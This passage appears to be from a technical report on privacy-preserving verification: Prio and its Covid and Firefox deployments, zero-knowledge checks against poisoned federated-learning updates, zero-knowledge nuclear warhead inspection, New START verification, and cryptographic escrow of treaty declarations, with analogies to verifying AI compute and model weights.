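Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh ran Prio on five servers around the world. Prio was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy, while a system using conventional zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower. For a survey with 434 yes-or-no questions, the client needed 26 milliseconds and the servers less than 2 milliseconds per submission.

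Prio protects privacy as long as one server is honest, but its result is reliable only if every server is honest. A dishonest server could change its sum, make an honest client's proof fail, or tell an accomplice $r$ in advance. This is tolerable when a few well-known organisations with no stake in the answer run the servers. If three rival developers each ran one, each could be sure that its own total stayed private, but any of them could falsify the result. They would need protocols that also protect the result from malicious servers, such as those with secret checksums. *SCIF* (Su, Bangalore and colleagues, 2025) aims for "full security", which usually means that cheaters can neither corrupt the result nor prevent the honest parties from getting it, and which generally requires an honest majority.

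### Counting Covid alerts

In 2020 Apple and Google built a system that used Bluetooth to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Health authorities wanted to know how many warnings phones were displaying, so that they could adjust the settings, but not who had received one. The two companies and three other organisations set up a version of Prio for phones whose owners agreed to take part. One of the three was the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit that runs the website-certificate service Let's Encrypt.

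| Operator in the US | Task | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Google | Check that each report comes from a genuine phone, remove the IP address and forward the pieces | Both pieces, encrypted |
| ISRG | Check the proofs and add up one set of pieces | One piece of each report |
| National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Check the proofs and add up the other set | One piece of each report |
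| MITRE, a nonprofit that works for the US government | Combine the two sums for the health authorities | Sums only |

Each report was a row of bits that showed, for example, which range a risk score fell into. Before splitting a bit, the phone flipped it with a probability of about 1 in 3,000. A flipped bit is still a 0 or a 1, so the proof still worked. This noise alone gives weak protection, with an $\varepsilon$ of 8, but no operator saw individual reports. For a sum over 100,000 phones, Apple and Google calculate an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.8, with a $\delta$ of 1 in 100,000. The typical error in that sum was only about 6.

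The proofs limited what a report could contain but not how many reports someone could send, so the system relied on Apple's and Google's own servers to keep out fake phones. MITRE also compared the lists of reports that ISRG and NIH had accepted, and discarded a batch if the lists differed. This comparison would reveal a disagreement about which reports to count, but not whether a server had changed its sum.

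Privacy depended on ISRG and NIH not colluding. The team put the two organisations' servers on different commercial clouds, Amazon's and Google's, so that no cloud company would hold both sets of pieces. In *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, an engineer's account of running the system, Geoghegan (2022) explains that a program in one cloud had to exchange credentials four times in succession to read a file in the other. A mistake in any part of this arrangement could leave a security hole that the cryptography could not repair. Testing was also difficult, because corrupted pieces look just like correct ones and a full test involved at least three organisations.

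Apple's and Google's servers handled both pieces of every report, so privacy also depended on the pieces' encryption, which used the elliptic curve P-256. The two companies said these servers kept nothing after forwarding the pieces.

The service started on 18 December 2020 (ISRG, 2023). Less than six months later, Aas and Gran (2021) reported in *ISRG Prio Services for Preserving Privacy in COVID-19 EN Apps* that ISRG had processed over two billion device metrics. Eleven US states and Washington, D.C., were using the system. Geoghegan believes it was one of the largest deployments of MPC at the time. The service lost its purpose when Google and Apple shut down exposure notifications on 18 September 2023 (Wehealth, *Exposure Notifications*).

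### Browsers and an unfinished standard

ISRG turned this work into Divvi Up, a service that collects usage statistics for other organisations. Its best-known user is Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox* (Pitman, 2023) gives the example of measuring how often people visit different web pages. Firefox sends one piece of each report to Divvi Up and the other to a Mozilla server, and Mozilla combines the two sums. Because Mozilla runs one server and receives the result, its users depend on ISRG to keep their individual reports private. Mozilla's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution* describes a second use, giving advertisers noisy totals that show how well their advertisements work.

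The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, is working on a common protocol for such systems. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies how clients, two servers and the recipient of the result communicate. Each report counts only once, and the recipient can collect each batch only once, so it can't isolate a late report by subtracting one total from another. Batches also have a minimum size, which protects people in a large group but would give little protection to a group of three developers.

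ISRG (2025) said that Divvi Up was already in production and that the standards were in their final stages. A year later, the standards are still drafts. The protocol reached draft 20 in October 2026, almost three years after the working group's target date for submission. The group has agreed on the text in principle, but the draft still needs revision and expert review. It also has to wait for the specification of the proofs, which Barnes and colleagues had brought to draft 22 by August.

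### Limits on model updates

In federated learning, each hidden contribution is an update, a long list of changes to a model, and an attacker can use one to poison the model. Without a limit, one phone among 6,500 could multiply its update by 6,500 and shift the average by the full original update. The usual defence is to limit either the size of every entry or the length of the whole update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

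Checking the sum of the squared entries is not enough to prove an update's length, because the sum can wrap around in modular arithmetic. Modulo 1009, the square of 45 is 2025, which becomes 7, so an update whose only non-zero entry is 45 would appear to have a length below 3. The phone must also prove that its entries are too small for the sum to wrap around, which usually requires a range proof for each entry.

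*RoFL* (2021) proves that each hidden contribution is within bounds using commitments and Bulletproofs, a type of zero-knowledge proof that needs no trusted set-up. The size of the proofs grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries in the contribution, but the time to make and check them grows in proportion to that number. Limiting the contribution's Euclidean length also requires a commitment to the square of each entry.

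*EIFFeL* (2021) lets the parties check updates with any test they can write as a program, and excludes the updates that fail. With 100 clients, 10% of them sending poisoned updates, it trained a model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The model was as accurate as one trained without poisoning, and each round took 2.4 seconds.

Bell and colleagues report that ACORN, their system for checking updates under secure aggregation, needs up to 80 seconds of computing per client for an update with 250,000 entries. If the time grows in proportion to the number of entries, an update to one of Gboard's models, which have 2 to 6 million parameters, could take 11 to 32 minutes, a heavy load for a phone even while it is charging.

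Cheaters can also try to stop a round from finishing. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a protocol that always gives the server the sum of the valid updates. One version of ACORN does the same, but it needs more rounds of messages as the number of clients grows, while *Armadillo* needs a fixed number. ISRG and others in the IETF are also working on Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement, a length check for Prio.

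Limiting the length of each update stops one phone from dominating the average, but a group of phones can still shift it together. If an attacker controls 65 of the 6,500 phones, or 1%, and sends the same update of the maximum length $C$ from each, the sum shifts by $65C$ in one direction. The noise that Google added to most Gboard models had a standard deviation of $7C$ in any one direction, so the shift is about nine times that. The attacker can repeat it whenever its phones take part. Honest phones' updates would counteract a shift that made ordinary predictions worse, but few of them affect how the model responds to a rare phrase, which may be all the attacker wants to change.

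Some systems therefore check an update's direction too. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), the server trains a reference model on clean data of its own. Each client proves in zero knowledge that its model $w$ is close to the reference $w_S$ and points in a similar direction:

$$\lVert w - w_S\rVert \le \tau_e, \qquad \frac{w \cdot w_S}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert w_S\rVert} \ge \tau_c.$$

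The server chooses the thresholds $\tau_e$ and $\tau_c$. If they are strict, the check will also reject honest people whose writing differs from the server's data, such as speakers of a minority dialect. If they are loose, a careful attacker can stay within them.

### A valid value can be false

All these proofs show only that the hidden value passes an agreed test. Geoghegan and colleagues call this validity and distinguish it from correctness. If a task took someone 30 seconds and they report 60, the report passes because 60 is within the allowed range. A report of −20 or a million would fail.

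Suppose developer A has used 60 units of compute but declares 40, while B and C truthfully declare 35 and 20. The declared total is 95, under the cap of 100, but the true total is 115. A can still give a valid proof that its declared number lies between 0 and 100. If the parties reveal only whether the declared total is under the cap, nobody else sees the 40 or can question it.

The range proof rules out negative entries, such as the −20 units that C could enter in a plain secret sum. A developer can therefore hide at most the compute it used itself.

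Outside evidence can make the test stricter. If A's electricity use implied at least 55 units, the others could require a proof that its number lies between 55 and 100, so 40 would fail. A proof can also tie the hidden number to a signed document. ISRG is working on Longfellow, a proof system that would let people use a digital identity card to prove they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth. A similar proof could show that A's hidden number matches a reading signed by a meter in its data centre.

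A could then no longer choose 40 freely, but the proof would not show whether A had tampered with the meter or was running chips that no meter covered. Only physical checks could reveal that. A developer could also sign a false reading itself if it could break P-256, the curve used in the signatures Longfellow is designed for.

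## Inspecting nuclear warheads without learning their design

Nuclear arms control has dealt with secret physical objects for decades. Treaties between the United States and Russia, such as New START, relied on counting missiles and bombers, which are large and hard to hide. A treaty that also covered stored warheads, or required countries to dismantle them, would need inspectors who could tell a real warhead from a fake. Otherwise a country could hand over dummies for destruction and keep the real weapons.

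Radiation measurements can identify a warhead, but they also reveal what it is made of and how its parts fit together. An inspector's government could use that information to improve its own weapons or find weaknesses in the host's. If that government has no nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty also restricts what the host may show it.

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes two ways to fake a warhead. In an isotopic hoax, the host replaces a valuable material, such as weapons-grade plutonium, with a cheaper one of the same shape, such as reactor-grade plutonium. In a geometric hoax, the materials are right but the shape is useless, for example rough slabs of plutonium instead of precisely made shells.

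### Attributes and templates

Glaser, Barak and Goldston compare the two established methods in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. In the attribute method, the parties agree on a few properties that a warhead must have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and a device checks for them. In the template method, the device records a detailed radiation fingerprint of a warhead known to be genuine and compares the fingerprints of other objects with it.

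Both methods normally need an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail, typically as a green or red light.

Under the attribute method, the host knows the minimum a warhead must contain, so it can remove any material above that amount. If the agreed minimum were 2 kilograms of plutonium and a warhead contained 4, the host could keep 2 kilograms and still pass. The agreed properties may also be secret. Governments have still preferred this method, mainly because it doesn't require a classified reference object. The template method can detect missing material and distinguish one type of warhead from another, but someone first has to establish that the reference object is real.

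### What governments built

From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on an attribute system in the Trilateral Initiative. *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative* (Nicholas, 2023) dates the initiative's launch to a meeting in Vienna on 17 September 1996. The two countries wanted to put fissile material from their weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in classified form. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* explains that they needed a new system because the IAEA had designed its normal safeguards for peaceful material.

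The planned device would count neutrons to estimate the mass of plutonium and measure gamma rays to determine its isotopic mix. Behind an information barrier, it would check that plutonium was present, that there was enough of it and that its isotopic mix was within agreed limits. This would show that a container held weapons-type plutonium, but not that it held a warhead. Inspectors also had to be able to test the device on unclassified material, which might be quite unlike anything it would later measure.

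The partners also drafted a model legal agreement, but the project ended when political priorities changed in Washington and Moscow. Scientists kept working on the device and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

The UK and Norway began what Hoibraten (2011) calls the first collaboration on verifying warhead dismantlement between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They swapped roles for their exercises, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and the UK the non-nuclear inspector. In December 2008 the two teams negotiated what the inspectors would be allowed to see. In June 2009 the British team monitored the dismantlement of an imaginary warhead at a mock-up facility in Norway. There the teams tested two information barriers they had designed together. According to the UK government (2010), this was the first field test of the project's technology.

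*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes further research on information barriers, controlling inspectors' access, and how people come to trust the inspection process. None of this work became part of a treaty, as the project was only research and Norway had no warheads for a treaty to cover.

The United States and the UK can practise more realistically with each other because a 1958 agreement lets them exchange classified weapons information. U.S. Department of Energy (2017) describes their joint programme. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that their exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily participants' confidence could be disrupted. Real opponents would probably find it harder to maintain confidence than these allies, who were only playing opponents.

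### Two sides, one box

The host must be sure that an information barrier doesn't leak the measurement, and the inspector must be sure that its green light accurately reflects that measurement. Designing the barrier together helps, but the host will probably supply the parts and keep the device between inspections, which could give the host chances to tamper with it.

A paper by Sébastien Philippe, Glaser and others explains that a host could hide a malicious change, known as a hardware Trojan, in a chip (*Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, proceedings of an Institute of Nuclear Materials Management workshop, 2014). Some Trojans alter only the chemical impurities that make a transistor work and leave the visible wiring unchanged.

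Inspectors could ask for ten copies of a circuit, use one chosen at random and take the rest apart. That would catch a host who swapped a single circuit, but perhaps not one who had altered all ten to malfunction only at a certain temperature. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host generally won't let inspectors examine the device again, because it may still hold secrets.

### Measuring without recording the secret

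Glaser, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton, worked with the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston to propose a protocol that does not need the barrier. Published in *Nature* in 2014, it is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. The detectors never record the warhead's secret image, so no device has to hide it.

They use bubble detectors, small vials of gel filled with microscopic droplets. A neutron that strikes the gel can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays there for someone to count later. The vials contain no electronics. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure, which for one detector position works like this:

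1. The inspector picks a deployed warhead at random as the reference. The host offers another for dismantlement, and both go into sealed containers.
2. The two sides agree on a number, $N_{\max}$, which is about what a detector would count with nothing in the beam. Suppose it is 1,000.
3. The inspector announces the angle from which she wants to measure the objects and the detector position.
4. The host knows the design and can work out that, say, 400 neutrons will register there. In private, it exposes two detectors to neutrons until each contains about 600 bubbles, then covers them so that nobody can see inside.
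5. The inspector chooses which detector goes behind the reference and which goes behind the other object.
6. The neutron beam adds about 400 bubbles to each. The inspector counts about 1,000 in both, which she already knew she would find if the host was honest.

A full inspection uses hundreds of positions, and a true match gives a flat image with about 1,000 bubbles everywhere.

The preload has to be slightly random. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the host put exactly 600 bubbles in every detector, the totals would average 1,000 but have a variance of only 400, and an inspector who saw enough totals could work out the secret count of 400 from that variance. If the preload also follows a Poisson distribution, the total has a mean and a variance of 1,000, whatever the warhead's design.

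Suppose the host offers a fake that lets 600 neutrons register instead of 400. If the host preloads both detectors with 600, the fake's detector will show 1,200. The host would do better to prepare one detector for each object and hope that the inspector matches each detector with its intended object.

| Object | With the 600 preload | With the 400 preload |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, adds 400 | 1,000 | 800 |
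| Fake, adds 600 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

Half the time, the inspector makes the pairing the host hoped for and sees 1,000 twice. Otherwise she sees 800 and 1,200. The host could instead preload both with 500. The counts would then be 900 and 1,100 in every round, a smaller error that repeated measurements would expose.

### How many rounds are enough

If each round catches a cheating host half the time, the host escapes $k$ rounds only by being lucky in all of them, which has a probability of $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \dots = 2^{-k}$. The chance of catching it is therefore

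$$1 - 2^{-k},$$

or about 97% after five rounds and 99.9% after ten. The rounds have to be independent, so each needs new preloads and a new random choice that the host cannot predict.

Real counts are noisy, so a wrong pairing can sometimes pass. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, call the largest probability of this $\beta$. They also consider testing many objects at once. With $n$ objects, including the reference, the host's best strategy gives it a chance of escaping one round of at most

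$$\frac1n + \Big(1 - \frac1n\Big)\beta.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, the host's chance of escaping detection in one round is 55% with two objects and 19% with ten. Five rounds with two objects then catch the host about 95% of the time, slightly less than the ideal 97%. Two rounds with ten objects catch the host about 96% of the time.

Noise can also make an honest host fail. If the test wrongly flags 5% of honest rounds, an honest host has a 23% chance of at least one failure in five rounds, so the parties have to repeat a failed test before accusing anyone. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), a review by experts from the US weapons laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos, points out that software can repeat a digital proof thousands of times, but a measurement on a warhead may take tens of minutes to hours. The experts doubt that inspectors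 could do many more than tens of measurements per object.

Deciding how much remaining doubt to accept is a political judgement, not a mathematical one. For example, Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that would have required inspections.

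### Tungsten, steel and bubbles

Glaser and colleagues first tested the idea in simulations, using a British Test Object, a 19-centimetre ball of concentric rings that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging systems. It contains 7.75 kilograms of tungsten and no nuclear material. In one simulation, the cheating host replaced all the tungsten with lead, and $N_{\max}$ was 1,000. With the alarm set to flag 5% of valid objects, the best statistical test needed 60 to 65 detectors to miss the fake less than 1% of the time, while other tests needed up to 150.

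Smaller changes are much harder to detect. The INMM paper estimates that a 95% chance of detecting the replacement of 7% of the tungsten may require an $N_{\max}$ of 32,000. Random variation is about 3% at a count of 1,000 and about 0.6% at 32,000.

Philippe and colleagues then built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their "warhead" was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, with seven bubble detectors behind it. Each exposure took about four minutes, and they combined ten per test to reach an $N_{\max}$ of about 1,200.

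An identical pattern produced a flat result, within the expected noise. Three fakes were unmistakable: a mirror image of the pattern, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth fake, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, produced a smaller deviation, and chance alone would produce one that large 1.3% of the time. The test would therefore have flagged it with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, but not at 1%.

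The experiment showed that the preloading works, but it used a single viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Princeton University (2016) listed several questions that the experiment left open, including whether anyone can safely irradiate a real warhead this way.

### Telling isotopes apart

Fast neutrons interact with different isotopes of an element in much the same way, so the Princeton method has trouble detecting fakes that differ only in their mix of isotopes. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) propose adding a beam of slower neutrons. They simulated this approach on an 8-centimetre plutonium sphere containing 93.7% plutonium-239 and a fake containing 81.2%.

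A group at MIT used gamma rays instead, following a design in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016). The nuclei of each isotope absorb gamma rays at particular energies and re-emit them, an effect called nuclear resonance fluorescence. The group's beam passes through the warhead and then hits a foil containing the same isotopes. Detectors measure the gamma rays from the foil, while thick lead shields them from gamma rays coming directly from the warhead. The more uranium-238 the warhead contains, the fewer gamma rays of the right energy reach the foil, and the weaker the foil's signal.

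The host makes the foil and keeps its thickness secret, so the inspector can't tell whether a weak signal is due to a lot of uranium in the warhead or little in the foil. But if the same foil stays in place for both the reference and the candidate, any difference between the two signals must come from the objects.

Vavrek and colleagues tried this with depleted uranium plates between layers of plastic that stood in for explosives. For the hoaxes, they replaced all or half of the uranium with lead sheets that put almost the same mass in the beam's path. According to Danagoulian's slides, with about an hour of measurement per object, the full hoax differed from the genuine object by 11 standard deviations and the half hoax by 5. Chance would produce a difference of 5 standard deviations less than once in a million tries. Danagoulian expects a real warhead to weaken the signal about sixfold,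 but says a beam 100 times stronger and ten times as many detectors would shorten the measurement to minutes.

The MIT protocol protects secrets less well than the Princeton one because its inspector sees a real measurement, disguised by the foil, instead of only numbers that she could have predicted. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol is not zero-knowledge and that its security is somewhat uncertain. The host can add plates of unknown thickness in front of the warhead, so that even an inspector who worked out the foil's composition would learn only about the warhead and plates combined.

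In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) tested a method that needed only about five minutes per object. It uses slow neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies. They tested it on cylinders of molybdenum and tungsten instead of plutonium. A box built to look identical to the genuine cylinder from the front passed at that angle but failed when they turned both objects by 45 or 90 degrees. The host has to supply a new secret filter for each angle, because comparing measurements through the same filter could reveal the object's shape.

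These neutrons barely penetrate explosives. A 6.5-centimetre layer, the estimated thickness in one Soviet design, would weaken the beam about a thousandfold. Engel and Danagoulian therefore assume that technicians first remove the plutonium core from the warhead, so inspectors must also watch the disassembly without learning the design.

### The warhead everyone must already trust

These comparisons show only that objects are alike. Marleau and colleagues note that if every object a host declared were identical, they could all be empty containers. For the comparisons to verify warheads, at least one object must be a real warhead, and no measurement in the protocol can establish that.

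The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a place where using a fake would harm its owner. Engel and Danagoulian describe an unannounced visit to a missile base, where inspectors pick a weapon at random and then keep it under joint guard and seal. A country that had put dummies on its missiles would have weakened its own deterrent. Comparing several randomly chosen warheads would further increase the chance of detecting a planted dummy.

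The Sandia review also found that the protocol protects the host's secrets only when everything goes right. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detector in the earlier example would contain only its 600 preloaded bubbles, and the inspector could subtract to get the secret 400. A slightly misplaced warhead would produce an image of its edges. The possibility of such leaks discourages cheating, since a host who submits a fake risks revealing part of a real design, but an honest host can also reveal secrets by accident. It also makes the equipment hard to test, because inspectors would like to see it reject a known fake, and any rejection can leak the preload.

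One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before counting the bubbles, which hides where a discrepancy occurred. Glaser and Goldston suggest another, based on a physical commitment. Someone photographs the detectors but leaves the film undeveloped while the host checks the detectors in private. If the detectors contain nothing secret, the host releases them, and the inspector compares them with the developed photographs to check that the host hasn't altered them. But a host who can withhold a result can also hide a failed test, so the parties would need a rule for how to interpret a refusal to release the detectors.

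### Work since then

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which includes countries with and without nuclear weapons, has worked through the whole dismantlement process in exercises. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that potentially applicable technologies, barriers and procedures should make multilateral monitoring possible, although tough challenges remain.

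Researchers disagree about how much computing to allow in the inspection equipment. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* proposes using a neural network to evaluate encrypted measurements. Encryption can hide the data from whoever runs the network, but both sides must still trust the detector that takes the measurements. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) aims instead to remove digital hardware from the entire verification chain. It also cites a recent study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines deep learning with an interactive zero-knowledge protocol. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) track declared warheads with cryptographic commitments and zkSNARKs instead of intrusive inspections.

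### Warheads and weights

Because a warhead is in only one place at a time, inspectors can seal its container, follow it to the dismantlement plant and know that there is one fewer when the work is done. An AI model's weights are a file, so a developer can delete them in front of an inspector and keep a copy elsewhere, which no examination of the deleted file would reveal. Seals and guards are therefore more useful for the chips that run a model than for the model itself.

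Comparing two sets of weights is much easier than comparing two warheads. Digital files have no measurement noise or misalignment, and a developer can commit to two files and prove in zero knowledge that they are identical. It is harder to decide which differences to allow. Treaty partners can tolerate small manufacturing differences between warheads because they hardly change what the weapon does. But small changes to a model's weights can remove its safety training, and its behaviour can stay the same even after the same numbers are extensively rearranged.

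AI also has no obvious reference object. The nearest equivalent to a warhead on a deployed missile is the model that a developer sells, since customers would notice if it were a dummy. An auditor could check that the model submitted for testing matches the one being sold. But a match would not show that the model is safe, and the developer might keep a more capable model for internal use only.

The attribute method needs no reference. A sealed computer could run secret tests on secret weights and display only a pass or a fail, but it would be another information barrier, and two parties who distrust each other would both have to trust it. The Princeton group avoided that problem by using a neutron beam, rather than electronics, to make the comparison. Large language models can't run without electronics, so AI inspectors will have to find a way to trust the chips.

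The inspector's last-minute choice carries over to AI better than the rest of the warhead protocol. Marleau and colleagues considered it valuable even without the bubble detectors, because it reduces how much the inspector has to trust the equipment. A developer could commit to the records of ten training runs before learning which ones an auditor will examine. If one record were false, an auditor who examined only three would have a 30% chance of catching it, whereas the warhead protocol tests every object in every round.

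None of these methods finds undeclared warheads. Glaser and Goldston call this problem very important but do not address it. The problem is likely to be worse for AI, because a secret copy of a model requires only storage, whereas a secret warhead requires fissile material. Running the copy at scale would still take a data centre.

The incentives to accept inspections may also differ. Daley argues that AI agreements can use arms control's methods, but that its strategic logic may not apply. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted parity and knew that each could still destroy the other. A developer or government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has less reason to accept inspections.

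## Committing to treaty declarations before revealing them

Checking that one warhead is genuine doesn't show how many others exist, and a treaty with a numerical ceiling needs that count. The most detailed recent attempt to verify such a count was New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026. Each country had its own ceilings instead of sharing a joint limit, so it knew all the figures it had to add up. The difficulty was convincing the other side that those figures were true and complete.

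### Counting what inspectors can see

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists three ceilings, which each country had to meet from February 2018:

| Ceiling | What counted toward it |
|---|---|
| 1,550 warheads | Every warhead on a deployed missile, plus one for each deployed nuclear bomber |
| 700 delivery vehicles | Deployed land-based missiles, submarine missiles and nuclear bombers |
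| 800 launchers | Missile launchers and nuclear bombers, deployed or not |

The negotiators agreed to count each heavy bomber as one warhead, although it can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons. Both countries normally keep these weapons in storage, so an inspector who looked inside a bomber would find nothing to count. A country with 50 bombers added 50 to its total, even though they could carry up to 1,000 weapons. The limit excluded stored warheads, which made it much easier to check but meant that it covered far fewer weapons than each side owned.

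### Lists, tags and eighteen visits

The two countries exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of the items under the treaty, including how many warheads each deployed missile carried. They also notified each other of changes. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, and report when it arrived, so that American satellites could follow it. According to the U.S. Department of State, the treaty also forbade interfering with such satellites.

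Each country could then make 18 short-notice inspections a year to check the lists against what was on site. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile or submarine base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, had allowed 28 inspections a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that some New START inspections gathered information that had taken two inspections under START I.

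Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier, so an inspector who found a single missile with no identifier, or with an identifier not listed in the database, had detected a violation without counting the others.

The arrangement kept little secret apart from the covered warheads. Each country told its rival where its missiles were. Both could accept this risk partly because their submarines at sea would survive an attack on the listed sites.

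### From suspension to expiry

Inspections stopped in 2020, when the two countries agreed to pause them because of Covid-19, and never resumed. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Russia formally suspended inspections and data exchanges on 28 February 2023 but said it would keep to the central limits. Russia demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that arms control talks include France and the UK. Better verification technology would not have met either demand.

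The United States then had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. These can be used to count silos and submarines, but counting the warheads inside a missile is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the resulting American assessment for 2024 that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times.

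In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for one more year, without verification. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When those six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to discuss keeping the limits. According to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report by a Russian state broadcaster, Russia's envoy in Geneva said in July that the United States had confirmed it was ready to return reserve warheads to service and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons.

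On 19 November the Chinese, Russian and American presidents agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). For now, no treaty caps Russian and American nuclear forces, and neither country can inspect the other's.

### A list under seal

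New START's open lists would not suit a weaker state. In 2018 negotiations, the United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear and missile sites. North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would become a list of targets if the talks failed.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that the state commit to its full list at the start and reveal it one entry at a time. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had explored a similar idea for confirming upper limits on warheads.

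The commitment is a hash tree. Suppose a treaty allows a state 75 missiles, and the state declares that many at four sites. It adds a random number to each entry and hashes the two together. A real system would use a standard hash function such as SHA-256, but a toy formula is enough to show the steps:

$$h(a,b) = a^2 + 7b \pmod{1009}.$$

| Site | Declared missiles | Random number | Hash of the entry |
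|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 341 | 513 |
| 2 | 30 | 806 | 488 |
| 3 | 25 | 127 | 505 |
| 4 | 8 | 590 | 158 |

The state then hashes the results in pairs. Sites 1 and 2 give $h(513, 488) = 209$, and sites 3 and 4 give $h(505, 158) = 854$. The state hashes these two numbers to get the root of the tree, $h(209, 854) = 218$, and hands over only this root.

Later, an inspector picks site 3. The state reveals the entry of 25, its random number, 127, and two hashes, 158 for site 4 and 209 for sites 1 and 2. The inspector calculates $h(25, 127) = 505$, then $h(505, 158) = 854$ and $h(209, 854) = 218$. This matches the root, so the entry was on the original list. She can't work out what the other entries contain because they include random numbers too. She can now visit site 3 and count.

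Suppose site 3 really holds 30 missiles. Without a commitment, the state could tell the truth about whichever site an inspector was about to visit and lie about the others to keep the declared total at 75. Even with a commitment, the toy formula would allow this, because 30 missiles and a random number of 376 also hash to 505. Nobody knows how to find a second matching pair like this for a modern hash function, so the state cannot change the 25 it committed to. It could still drive five missiles away before the inspector arrives. Philippe and colleagues therefore propose that the state agree not to move items between sites, and they suggest using satellites to watch for movements.

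### One leaf for every square mile

For North Korea, Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over the map and give each point an entry in the tree. They expect only 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all the entries would record that there is no site at that point. Opening an entry takes 18 hashes and doesn't reveal how many sites exist.

Each entry can have layers. The outer one might give a site's location and type, along with a hash of the inner one, which lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium stored there. This lets the state reveal that a site exists months before it reveals what the site contains. Inspectors also supply a random number for the state to include in its commitment, which proves that the state made the commitment after receiving the number.

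Rivals may not trust the same hash function. Perry and Zhukov's system for tracking individual warheads joins the output of the American SHA-256 to that of a Russian function. A cheater would have to break both functions at once to rewrite an entry. The combination protects secrecy less well, because a flaw in either function could expose the entry.

The escrow only delays disclosure, because the inspectors have the whole list by the end of the process. The talks with North Korea broke down in 2019, and no government is publicly known to have used the scheme.

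### What sampling catches

Inspectors don't have to open every entry to deter false ones. If a list has $N$ entries, of which $f$ are false, and inspectors check $n$ at random, the chance that they find at least one false entry is

$$1 - \binom{N-f}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n} \;\approx\; 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{f}{N}\Big)^{n}.$$

If 50 of the 500 missiles on a list each carried one more warhead than declared, ten random checks, New START's annual quota at bases with deployed weapons, would expose the cheating about 65% of the time. If only five missiles carried an extra warhead, the chance would drop to about 10% a year, or 64% over ten years. Sampling is therefore much better at catching large-scale cheating than small violations. That is tolerable when five warheads are 0.3% of the ceiling, but it would be less tolerable under a limit that a single item could break.

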